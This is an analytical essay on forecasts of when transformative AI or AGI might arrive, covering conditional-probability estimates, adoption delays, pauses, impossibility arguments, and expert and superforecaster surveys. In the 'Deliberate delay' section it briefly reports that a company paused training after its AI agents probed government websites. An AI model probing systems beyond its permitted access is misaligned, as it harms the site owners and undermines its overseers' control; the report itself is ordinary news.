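*Slowdown After 2028* also argues that training on checkable answers mostly brings out abilities a model already has. In tests from 2025, models without this training did better than models with it once both had enough attempts at each problem, somewhere between 8 and 400. The later mathematics scores are hard to explain if this training adds so little, although the newer models also had more ordinary training, which may have contributed.

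As Ord cautions, companies can train heavily on whatever a program can score, so progress on tests is now weaker evidence of progress on work that nobody is testing. A shortage of text may also slow progress. The LessWrong essay estimates that a model trained on a $140 billion system could need 1,400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the largest public archive of the web held about 240 trillion. People learn from far less, so a more efficient method must be possible, but we don't know how long it will take to find.

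### Conditions that must all hold

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reach a much lower figure in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, list ten things that must happen first, and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Condition, by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
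| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn tasks faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for human-level work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail the work | 70% |
| Harm or delay caused by AI does not derail it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
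| A pandemic does not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

The probabilities of the first five conditions multiply to about 1% and those of the last five to 38%, so the chance that all ten hold is 0.4%. The general warning is sound, because people who check the steps one by one easily miss that ten conditions with a 90% chance each would all hold only 35% of the time.

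Multiplying the estimates gives too low a result if the conditions tend to hold together and the estimates do not reflect this. Suppose, for illustration, that the first five percentages are estimates for each condition separately. Suppose also that there is a one in four chance that AI research goes well in general, in which case the five conditions have chances of 95%, 90%, 55%, 90% and 85%. To keep the overall percentages in the table unchanged, their chances must otherwise be 48%, 23%, 3%, 50% and 33%. The chance that all five hold then rises from 1% to 9%, and the final estimate from 0.4% to 3.4%. If the overlap is as large as possible, all five hold whenever the least likely one does, and the final estimate is 6%.

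Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they already estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. That is the right method, but it is hard to apply. The 16% for cost, for instance, should be the estimate of someone who has just learned that AI has the right algorithms and learns faster than people. Most people who learned that would revise many of their other estimates too. A critic made a similar point about the 70% for war, which rests largely on Taiwan's importance for chips. Taiwan would matter less in a world that had already expanded chip production massively. One of the two authors called this a great criticism and accepted that their odds might be too pessimistic.

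Allowing for bypasses changes the estimate even more. The same critic named three events that could put AI back on course after some condition had failed: an international race, an expensive superintelligence that makes the missing discoveries, and an investment boom fed by fast growth. If each has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 14%, and the estimate becomes 0.99 × 14% + 0.01 × 38%, or about 14%. If each has a 1% chance, the estimate is still over 3%. The author who replied agreed that including such routes was very reasonable and gave much higher numbers.

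Some of the conditions are also unnecessary if arrival is defined differently. For example, AI that automates research needs no robots at first, and could later help design them. The cost condition, which lowers the combined probability most, relies on a high estimate of how much computation a brain performs. Critics pointed out that AI already matched people at many visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computation that estimate implied.

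This removes the reason for thinking arrival by 2043 almost impossible, though it doesn't make it likely. The last five conditions are also mostly about delay. A war or depression that stopped AI in the 2030s would probably not stop it for the rest of the century, so a forecaster who takes these risks seriously should mainly raise the probability of arrival in the later period.

### From capable AI to a changed economy

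Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that AI will take decades to transform the economy even if its abilities keep improving quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, which is slower, and changing how organisations operate, which is slower still. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want evidence before they allow a new system.

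Any test based on what has happened to the world also depends on how quickly AI is put to use. Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately estimates how long it will then take for AI to do half of those jobs in practice, giving a 25% chance that it takes less than 3 years and a 50% chance that it takes less than 10. He gives no 75% figure because he expects other changes to have made the question obsolete by then.

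Suppose that figure is 20 years, about as long as personal computers took to spread once they became invaluable for most jobs. If the delay is also independent of when AGI arrives, the chance that AI is doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2046 is about 43%, compared with about 76% for AGI. The delay alone moves about a third of the total probability beyond twenty years, with no change in beliefs about the technology.

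Alexander doubts that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies. A company that adopts computers has to hire people to install and secure them and to train the staff. AGI could do this work itself, starting the day the company signs a contract. He also expects AI to surpass the best humans in most fields about four years after AGI, while human-level AI is still spreading. The more capable AI should be even better at working out how to fit into a business. The early evidence supports him. Speakers on an Epoch AI podcast describe the spread of AI so far as extraordinarily fast, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than that of computer companies at the same stage.

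Regulation can delay the use of an AI system even if the system is good at integrating itself, since a hospital, for example, cannot use a system that the law forbids. Alexander attributes almost all of the chance of a gap longer than ten years to regulation, though he notes that the self-driving taxi company Waymo has faced a regulatory delay of only about five years. Many office jobs need no permit, and AI's success in them would put pressure on the regulated professions.

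A long delay in adoption is most plausible if AI stays near the human level for a decade or more. It is least plausible if AI soon takes over AI research, because a few companies could then transform science and technology before most employers had changed how they work. Someone who uses Ord's threshold, which AI could meet by doubling the rate of technological progress, should therefore lower their probability of arrival within twenty years much less to allow for slow adoption than someone whose threshold is the automation of half of all jobs.

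### Deliberate delay

AI companies stopped some of their own work several times in 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites, and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls on the industry to coordinate its pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him.

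Pauses of a few weeks make almost no difference to a forecast measured in decades, and a company's rivals may keep working in the meantime. Even if all progress stopped for five years from January 2027 and then resumed where it left off, the soon period would lose only the probability that the original forecast gave to 2042–2046. Under the forecast that starts at 6% and drops to 1.5%, the period's probability would fall from 41% to 37%. Moving a forecaster's median from 2028 to after 2046 would take a pause of about eighteen years.

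Research may also be faster after a pause than before it. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. At full speed, going from an automated coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes about 18 months. Suppose companies stopped research for two years at the start of that period but kept installing chips. The model's values imply that they would restart at four times the speed and finish in about six and a half months, so the pause would delay the result by only one year. A five-year pause would delay it by about three and a half years. An agreement would have to limit chips as well as research for the delay to last as long as the pause.

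Such an agreement would also need both leading countries. Alexander gives a 15% chance that, if the United States decided to seek a pause and approached China, the talks would produce a well-designed pause that satisfied both. He thinks seeking one would be out of character for the Trump administration. If the chance of a US approach were nevertheless one in three, the chance of such a pause would be 5%. Even if the pause lasted ten years with no catching up afterwards, it would lower the forecast from 41% to 32%, so a 5% chance of it lowers the forecast by only about half a point.

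## The chance of no arrival within seventy years

Wars, regulation and pauses that last a few years matter even less for arrival by 2096 than for arrival by 2046. Only something more lasting could hold back transformative AI for seventy years. Human-level AI could be impossible, at least on computers, or it could take more than seventy years of work. A catastrophe or a long economic decline could end the effort, or people could ban the technology and keep the ban in force.

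Few people have studied this outcome directly. Cotton-Barratt set it aside, and most forecasters calculate its probability by subtracting the chance of arrival from 100%. That probability combines four causes that take different kinds of evidence to assess.

### Arguments that AGI is impossible

In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that mathematics rules out AGI. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning in steps. The brain is a complex system. Engineers can match its intelligence only by emulating it in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. Such a model is impossible for any complex system, so AGI is impossible too.

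Landgrebe and Smith give two reasons why predictions of complex systems fail. A system's next state depends on much more than its last one or two states, and averaging its behaviour over time and space loses information. They conclude that past data are a poor guide to the future and that no amount of training data would be enough.

A common reply is that the brain is a physical object with general intelligence, so the laws of physics allow such objects. Evolution produced it without a model that predicted its behaviour, so engineers may not need one either. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing anyone builds could be generally intelligent. It doesn't prove that a digital computer could be, and Landgrebe and Smith deny that the brain is a machine of any kind. If they are right about computers but wrong about brains, engineers would have to build intelligence out of something else,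 which would be possible but might take more than seventy years.

Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, mainly attacks the demand for exact prediction. People drive and hold conversations without predicting exactly what will happen. A self-driving car has to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but it doesn't need a proof that it will have none. He also argues that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the mathematics we know is inadequate, not that no other kind could work. Smith allows for this possibility in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), where he says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus.

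Part of the argument has also become less plausible since it was first made. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, started from the premise that human behaviour in dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically, and concluded that no program could reproduce it. Language models now converse fluently on almost any subject, so the premise holds only if "dialogue" means something much stricter than fluent conversation. Their *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) replies that recent audits seriously undermine the benchmark results people cite as progress towards general intelligence. Such audits can show that test scores are inflated, but they are weak evidence against a conversational ability that anyone can check by talking to a model.

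A 2024 paper claimed to prove, using the theory of computation, that learning from data cannot produce AGI in any practical amount of computing time. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a gap in that proof. The first paper's introduction is about learning human behaviour, but its proof is about learning an arbitrary pattern of behaviour from a very broad class. A learning method could fail on some patterns in that class and still succeed on the human one. The reply does not prove that AGI is possible, and it states that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

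A valid proof would settle the matter. Without one, any number, including Davidson's starting weights of 10% and 20%, is a judgement about how likely it is that some argument of this kind is sound.

### Possible, but more than seventy years away

Base rates and projections of computing power give very different chances of no arrival. Davidson's calendar-year rule, which uses base rates, gives 84% even though it assumes that AGI is possible, while Cotra's biological anchors, which project computing power, give 26%.

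Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability of transformative AGI at 0.4% by 2043 and 41% by 2100. For the 2100 estimate, they dropped one of their conditions, that AI must learn faster than people, because an AGI invented in 2060 or 2070 would still have decades to learn.

| Condition, by 2100 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 85% |
| Human-level work costs less than $25 an hour | 75% |
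| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail the work | 90% |
| Harm or delay caused by AI does not derail it | 95% |
| War does not derail it | 90% |
| A pandemic does not derail it | 95% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 98% |

The probabilities of the four technical conditions multiply to 57%, which leaves a 43% chance that the technology is not ready by 2100. Cost is the biggest obstacle, so someone who thinks AGI needs much less computation than assumed in these estimates should put that chance well below 43%.

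### Catastrophe and long decline

The evidence on catastrophes comes from past wars, pandemics and depressions, and from forecasts of future ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected several estimates of these risks. The last column below shows what each estimate implies over seventy years if the yearly risk stays the same.

| Event | Estimate | Over seventy years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war that kills at least 10% of people | 2% by 2050 | 5% |
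| Engineered pandemic that kills at least 1% of people | 3% by 2050 | 7% |
| Engineered pandemic that kills over a billion people | 10% by 2100 (2008 survey) | 8% |
| Natural pandemic like the 1918 flu | 1% a year | 51% |
| Economic depression | 0.5% a year | 30% |

None of these estimates covers how long AI research would stop, which is what matters here. The 1918 flu killed about 1% of humanity, and science went on. In the Great Depression, American patent applications fell by over 40% and did not return to their earlier peak until the 1960s, but people still invented a great deal in the 1930s. War might even speed AI up. Hadshar, writing about a 2022 forecasting tournament, notes that one team thought a war could do this by starting an arms race.

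If transformative AI had a 2% chance of arriving each year, the chance of no arrival in seventy years would be 24%. If a disaster stopped all progress for the first twenty of those years, that chance would rise to 36%. A 10% chance of such a disaster therefore adds only about one percentage point to the chance of no arrival.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reason in the same way. Their estimate of the chance that war derails AGI falls from 30% for 2043 to 10% for 2100, and their estimate for a pandemic falls from 10% to 5%. A longer period gives wars and pandemics more chances to happen, but it also leaves more time to recover. An invasion of Taiwan would probably delay AI by years, which would hardly matter over seventy years. To prevent arrival by 2096, a catastrophe has to destroy the ability to build advanced computers, or the interest in doing so, for most of the period. It also has to happen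 before transformative AI arrives, so a disaster caused by that AI does not count.

### A lasting ban

A ban has to hold until 2096, and there is little evidence on how likely that is. In Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* question set, forecasters gave a 25% chance that by 2035 the United States and China will both be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. Such a treaty could fall far short of a ban. If one in five such treaties became a full ban, and a ban had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, the overall chance of a ban that lasts sixty years would be 1.5%. If the yearly chance of collapse were 0.5%, it would be 3.7%. These figures leave out bans that start after 2035.

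A serious accident could lead governments to regulate AI much more strictly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Many technologies have caused accidents of that size without being permanently banned, so this is at most a forecast of pressure for a ban.

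Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 10% chance that regulation derails AGI, which is the closest thing to a published estimate. They count any regulation that delays AGI past 2100, including rules that only make the work slow and expensive. They give another 5% chance that AI itself causes the delay, for instance if an expensive superintelligence warned people to slow down.

### Combining the four routes

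Adding the four probabilities counts some futures twice, such as one in which AGI is impossible and a nuclear war also ends AI research. We can avoid this by multiplying the chances of escaping each route, where each chance assumes that the earlier routes have not prevented arrival.

A permanent collapse prevents transformative AI only if it happens first and AI would otherwise have arrived within the seventy years. It therefore adds much less to the chance of no arrival than its own probability. Suppose a collapse has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, or about 7% over seventy years. If transformative AI has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the risk of collapse raises the probability of no arrival by only two points, from 24% to 26%. The collapse prevents AI in about 3% of the futures in which it would otherwise have arrived.

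The other inputs in this example are a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, a 24% chance that it takes more than seventy years if it is possible, and a 5% chance that a lasting ban prevents AGI that would otherwise arrive.

| Route | Chance of blocking arrival | Share of all futures | Arrival still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Too hard | 24% | 21.6% | 68.4% |
| Catastrophe | 3% | 2.1% | 66.3% |
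| Lasting ban | 5% | 3.3% | 63.0% |

The chance of no arrival is 37%, less than the 42% given by adding the four inputs. The two routes about technology account for more than four fifths of the 37%. Doubling the chances of both catastrophe and a ban would raise the total only to 42%, so a forecaster should spend most of their effort on the first two rows.

The routes also affect one another. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think war and regulation become more likely as AGI gets close, because rival countries would feel threatened and workers would fear for their jobs. A forecaster who estimates the chance of a ban from today's politics may therefore underestimate how likely one is when AGI is close and a ban would make a difference.

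### How the weight on impossibility changes

Each year without arrival makes it more likely that AGI is impossible, because that hypothesis predicted the outcome with certainty and its rivals did not. Let w be the starting weight on impossibility, and let S be the chance of getting through a given number of years without arrival if AGI is possible. The new weight is

w / (w + (1 − w) × S)

If the weight w is 10% at the end of 2026, the other 90% goes to a rule with a 2% chance of arrival each year. After one year without arrival, S is 0.98 and w rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.98), or 10.2%. After twenty years without arrival, S is 0.668 and w is 14%.

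How fast the weight grows depends on what the forecaster expected if AGI is possible:

| If AGI is possible | End of 2026 | End of 2046 | End of 2076 | End of 2096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's calendar-year rule (1/300) | 10% | 10.5% | 11% | 12% |
| 2% chance each year | 10% | 14% | 23% | 31% |
| 6% chance each year | 10% | 28% | 71% | 89% |

Seventy more years of failure would teach us very little under Davidson's rule, because the rule makes failure likely. Someone who gives AGI a 6% chance each year would have to conclude, if it had not arrived by the 2070s, that it is probably impossible or that the 6% was wrong. Most people would revise the 6% first, which is a reason to spread the starting weight over several rules.

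Under the 2% rule, the probability of transformative AI is 33% within twenty years and 42% in the fifty years after that, with a 24% chance of no arrival in that time. Reserving 10% for the possibility that it is impossible changes these to 30%, 38% and 32%. The ratio of the first to the second stays at 0.78 because both fall by the same proportion.

The formula accounts only for whether AGI has arrived, but progress lowers the weight on AGI being impossible. Suppose researchers observe an ability that is twice as likely to appear if AGI is possible as if it is impossible. The weight then falls from 10% to 5.3%, and under the 2% rule it would take 34 years without arrival to return to 10%. Fluent conversation by machines is arguably evidence at least this strong, since the 2019 argument ruled out programs that could reproduce human dialogue.

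### The effect of a strict test

People who expect the same AI capabilities in every year of the century can still disagree about the chance of no arrival if they use different tests for arrival. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not count a superhuman AGI that is expensive to run. Without the conditions on cost and robots, their estimates for the other conditions would multiply to a 60% chance of arrival by 2100 instead of 41%, and the chance of no arrival would fall from 59% to 40%.

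The tournament that Hadshar describes has a more extreme case. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists. Another was whether yearly world output would ever exceed its previous record by more than 15%, a common test for transformative AI.

| Chance of no arrival by 2100 (2022 forecasts) | Bostrom affirms AGI | Growth above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 97% |
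| Experts | 15% | 81% |

The forecasters finished before ChatGPT was released, so their estimates are out of date, but the gap between the columns is still informative. Most of the forecasters evidently thought that AGI could exist for decades without making the economy grow that fast. That is an opinion about economics, but a reader who doesn't check the question could easily mistake the 97% for doubt about AI.

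Forecasts in the AI Impacts survey also depend on the test for arrival. Respondents' median date for full automation of labour is after 2096, decades later than their median for HLMI. Anyone who quotes a high chance of no arrival should therefore state the test used.

### "Not by 2100" and "never"

Almost all published figures are about arrival by a certain date. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 20% chance that most of the panel would not agree before 2100 that AGI exists. That 20% includes AGI arriving in 2101, as well as AGI that already exists but that half the panel refuses to recognise. The 59% from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is also about 2100, and both say that AGI is possible.

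The claim that transformative AI will never arrive is much stronger than the claim that it won't arrive within seventy years. Survivors of most catastrophes could rebuild and try again, and a ban would have to last as long as anyone was able to break it. Apart from human extinction, the main reason to expect "never" is therefore that transformative AI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith defend that claim but don't give a probability. Davidson gives it 10%, but he assumed that figure at the outset and did not derive it from evidence.

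In the example with a 10% starting weight on "never" and a 2% yearly chance of arrival otherwise, the probability of no arrival by 2096 is 32%. Of that, 10 points are for never arriving and 22 are for arriving after 2096. If 2096 passed without transformative AI, the forecaster would still give a 69% chance that it arrives eventually.

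## What AI researchers and forecasters say

All the methods so far require someone to choose the inputs, such as a first-trial probability, a computing requirement or the odds of a lasting ban. A more direct approach is to ask people who know the subject for dates and probabilities. Thousands of AI researchers have answered such questions since 2016, and smaller groups of forecasters answer them regularly. Their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded and who chooses to reply.

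### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, with almost the same questions each time.

| Round | Researchers | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | After 2121 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the first two rounds, the group wrote to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added four more venues and wrote to about 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group tried to get a fair sample by contacting every author whose address it could find, describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", sending many reminders and paying respondents about $50. Fifteen percent took part. A later survey of AI researchers, similar in size and recruiting, had a 4% response rate.

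AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round of this survey. The group collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, so they predate everything AI systems did in 2025 and 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and then removed people it had invited by mistake.

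The median date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next round, which AI Impacts ran only fourteen months later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those last two rounds. The 13-year move reflects a small change in probability, because the curve is very flat in the middle of the century. Researchers in 2022 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060, and on the 2023 curve that chance is about 56%.

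Their expectations for particular tasks moved much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks in both rounds, and the expected dates moved earlier by an average of one year, though for 11 of the tasks they moved later.

### How three answers become one curve

Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The analysts then fit a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times. It makes the probability of arrival t years after the survey proportional to

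t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

where k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches or compresses it in time. The analysts choose the values that bring the cumulative curve closest to the respondent's three probabilities. For each calendar year, they then take the mean of the probabilities on everyone's curves.

A gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually. If a respondent thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI will never arrive, the fitted curve can only represent that as a very long wait. The surveys can therefore be used to estimate the chance that HLMI won't arrive by 2096, but not the chance that it never will.

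The analysts average probabilities because averaging years gives absurd results. Adamczewski found that the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL in the raw 2023 answers was about 784,000 years, because a few people had entered enormous numbers. The median was 70 years.

He prefers to take the median of the probabilities in each year, though he has very little confidence that this is better than the mean. The choice makes a large difference to the three periods. Imagine five respondents who give these chances of arrival:

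| | By end of 2046 | By end of 2096 |
|---|---|---|
| Five respondents | 0%, 2%, 10%, 60%, 90% | 10%, 60%, 95%, 99%, 100% |
| Mean | 32% | 73% |
| Median | 10% | 95% |

The mean forecast is 32% for arrival by 2046, 40% for arrival between 2046 and 2096, and 27% for no arrival by 2096. The median forecast is 10%, 85% and 5%. Most respondents think arrival by 2046 is unlikely, so the median for that period is low, but the two who disagree raise the mean. Most also think arrival by 2096 is almost certain, and those who doubt it lower the mean. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he examined. Using medians instead of means moves probability from both ends of the curve to the middle, which here is the period from 2046 to 2096.

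The median shows what a typical researcher believes, but the mean is a better guide for someone who thinks any of the respondents might be right. A person planning under uncertainty is closer to that second position.

### HLMI and FAOL in the three periods

The 2023 curve for HLMI passes 10% in 2027, 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The curve for FAOL passes 10% in 2037 and 20% in 2051. It reaches 50% in 2116 in the published paper, or 2110 in Adamczewski's reanalysis, and doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Interpolating between these points, with Adamczewski's figures where the two differ, and removing the years before 2027 gives:

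| 2023 round | Soon | Later | No arrival | Soon-to-later ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 44% | 27% | 29% | 1.6 |
| FAOL | 15% | 27% | 58% | 0.54 |
| Average of the HLMI and FAOL curves | 29% | 27% | 44% | 1.1 |
| Adamczewski's pooled curve, using medians | 16% | 56% | 28% | 0.29 |

Researchers give a 27% chance of arrival in the fifty years after the next twenty, whether they are asked about tasks (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) or occupations (full automation of labor, or FAOL). Although the two questions sound almost alike, the chance of arrival within twenty years is 29 percentage points lower for FAOL than for HLMI, and the chance of no arrival in either period is 29 points higher.

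The last two rows use the same answers to both questions. Averaging them gives a ratio of about 1, and pooling them by medians gives 0.29. Because 0.29 is below 0.4, it implies a yearly chance of arrival that rises over the century, though perhaps few respondents believe this. Most of the difference between the two ratios comes from the switch to medians, since Adamczewski found that his better-fitting curves hardly matter.

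The dates from the latest round split the same way. If the HLMI curve kept its 2023 shape and every waiting time shortened in proportion, about half of the probability would now fall in the soon period. For FAOL, slightly more than half would still fall after 2096. The gap between the two medians has narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, but it is still longer than the fifty-year later period.

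Answers about individual tasks favour the earlier dates. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, including wiring a new house, writing a good machine-learning paper and solving famous open problems in mathematics. The longest median estimate was 27 years, for the famous problems. The 24-year estimate for HLMI fits with that, but the 93-year estimate for automating the last occupation is hard to reconcile with it, because no listed task has an estimate even a third as long. However, the list may leave out whatever people find hardest to imagine a machine doing.

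Part of the gap may come from respondents misreading the FAOL question. The question asks only about feasibility, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If many respondents read it the same way, their answers are too late as forecasts of what machines can do, but could still be reasonable forecasts of when the labour market will have changed.

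Researchers also disagree more than the average suggests. In Adamczewski's pooled results, the middle half of respondents gave anywhere from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, the probabilities cluster near zero and near 100%, so very few respondents hold a view close to the average of about 43% by 2096. Researchers seem unaware of how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much their views on the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% answered "a lot".

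### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks half of its respondents to name the years by which an event will be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. It gives the other half a set of dates and asks how likely the event is by each. The median answers about HLMI in 2023 were:

| Respondents who had to name | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Implied soon period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
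| Years | 10% in 5 years | 50% in 20 years | 90% in 50 years | 51% |
| Probabilities | 10% in 10 years | 30% in 20 years | 50% in 40 years | 31% |

When AI Impacts asked researchers for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had an even chance of arriving, the typical answer was 20 years away. Other researchers were asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years, and their typical answer was 30%. AI Impacts assigned people to the two groups at random, so the difference comes from the form of the question.

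Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and got even odds after 17 years in the first group and 34 in the second. Counted from 2023, that is 2040 or 2057, so the first date falls within the next twenty years and the second in the fifty years after that. A similar gap appears for single occupations. When asked for the year by which machines would have an even chance of being able to replace retail salespeople, 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier, but when others were asked for the probability that machines could do so by 2043, only about half answered 50% or more.

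The two forms probably give different answers because naming a year for 90% makes people picture the event happening, whereas someone who doubts it can enter a low probability when given a date. The choice of dates may also influence people, since a respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that these cover the reasonable range and spread their answers across it. Nobody knows which form gives the better forecast. AI Impacts gives them equal weight, which is a sensible compromise, but no evidence supports it.

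For estimating the three probabilities, this effect matters as much as most real disagreements about AI. It shifts the probability of transformative AI within twenty years by 20 percentage points, and forecasters seldom publish their forecasts in both forms.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions). In the survey wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute first asked for the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100, and then for the year, assuming that it does. This order let doubters give a low probability before they had to name a year.

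Earlier, the experts' answers led to estimates of 33% for arrival within twenty years, 45% for the fifty years after that and 22% for no arrival in either period. The 33% is the 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 multiplied by a 41% chance that, if it does, it arrives by the end of 2046.

The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, so their soon period gets slightly under 40%.

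Multiplying two medians is an approximation, and it can be a poor one. Imagine a panel of three people:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2046, if before 2100 | By 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panellist | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| Second panellist | 80% | 41% | 33% |
| Third panellist | 40% | 60% | 24% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 41%, and their product is 33%. But the median of the last column, which shows the three panellists' beliefs about 2046, is 24%. The product is too high because the third panellist doubts that AGI will come at all but thinks it will come early if it does. Someone with each panellist's full answers could avoid this error by multiplying each panellist's probabilities before taking the median.

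Panellists also have to predict agreement, because they forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. An institute that wants to score forecasts needs an event it can check. If a panellist is 95% sure that AGI will exist before 2100, and thinks there is an 84% chance that most of the panel will accept it if it does, the right answer is 80%. The 15-point difference comes only from doubt about agreement. Agreement may also come years after AGI does, which would make the forecast dates later than the panel's actual expectations for AGI.

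The Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes AGI in two ways, which adds further uncertainty. The main text compares AI with a professional at the 90th percentile, but a footnote describes the harder test of beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A panellist with the footnote's version in mind would give later dates.

An earlier wave caused a dispute over similar wording. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best matched how AI had developed. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute's report presented as a 23% probability of the scenario. Critics, among them the blogger titotal, objected that the share of panellists who choose a scenario is not the probability that it happens. A panellist who gave the rapid scenario no chance, but expected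 23% of the panel to choose it, would still answer 23%. According to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute accepted the point and changed its report to give the number as a share of panellists.

The 2026 AGI question doesn't have that fault, because panellists gave a probability and the institute reported it as one. But the panellists were still forecasting what a group of people will say.

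### AI as important as agriculture

In the same wave, the institute asked about AI's effect on society, which is a closer measure of transformative AI than AGI is. It used Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by that effect. Electricity is at level 8, the "technology of the century", agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists divided their probability among the levels AI might have reached by 2040.

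Experts gave level 8 the highest probability, 35%. They gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which together make a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. The superforecasters' total for those two levels was 31.5%. The experts' answers about AGI imply only about a 22% chance by the same year.

The forecasts differ partly because the 35% is a mean and the 22% comes from medians, and a few very high forecasts can raise a mean a lot. But they may also be consistent. Under Karnofsky's definition, AI could be transformative by changing the world as much as farming did, even if it couldn't beat strong professionals in every office job. If the yearly chance that produces 35% by 2040 stayed the same, the chance within twenty years would be about 46%. LEAP's AGI forecast is therefore a conservative estimate for transformative AI, at least for the next twenty years.

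The institute had asked the panel the same question nine months earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose by 0.20, to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, to 7.89. Most people hardly changed their answers, though about 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

### Superforecasters since 2022

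In the 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, superforecasters were more sceptical than experts. Their probability was 10 percentage points lower for AGI by 2100 and 16 points lower for world output growing by more than 15% a year.

By 2026, the experts and superforecasters in LEAP gave the same probability of AGI before 2100, but the superforecasters expected it three years sooner. The median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

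The tests and participants differed between 2022 and 2026, so the numbers can't measure how much superforecasters' views have changed. But it is fair to say they are no longer the sceptical group that people cited in 2022 as a check on AI experts' enthusiasm.

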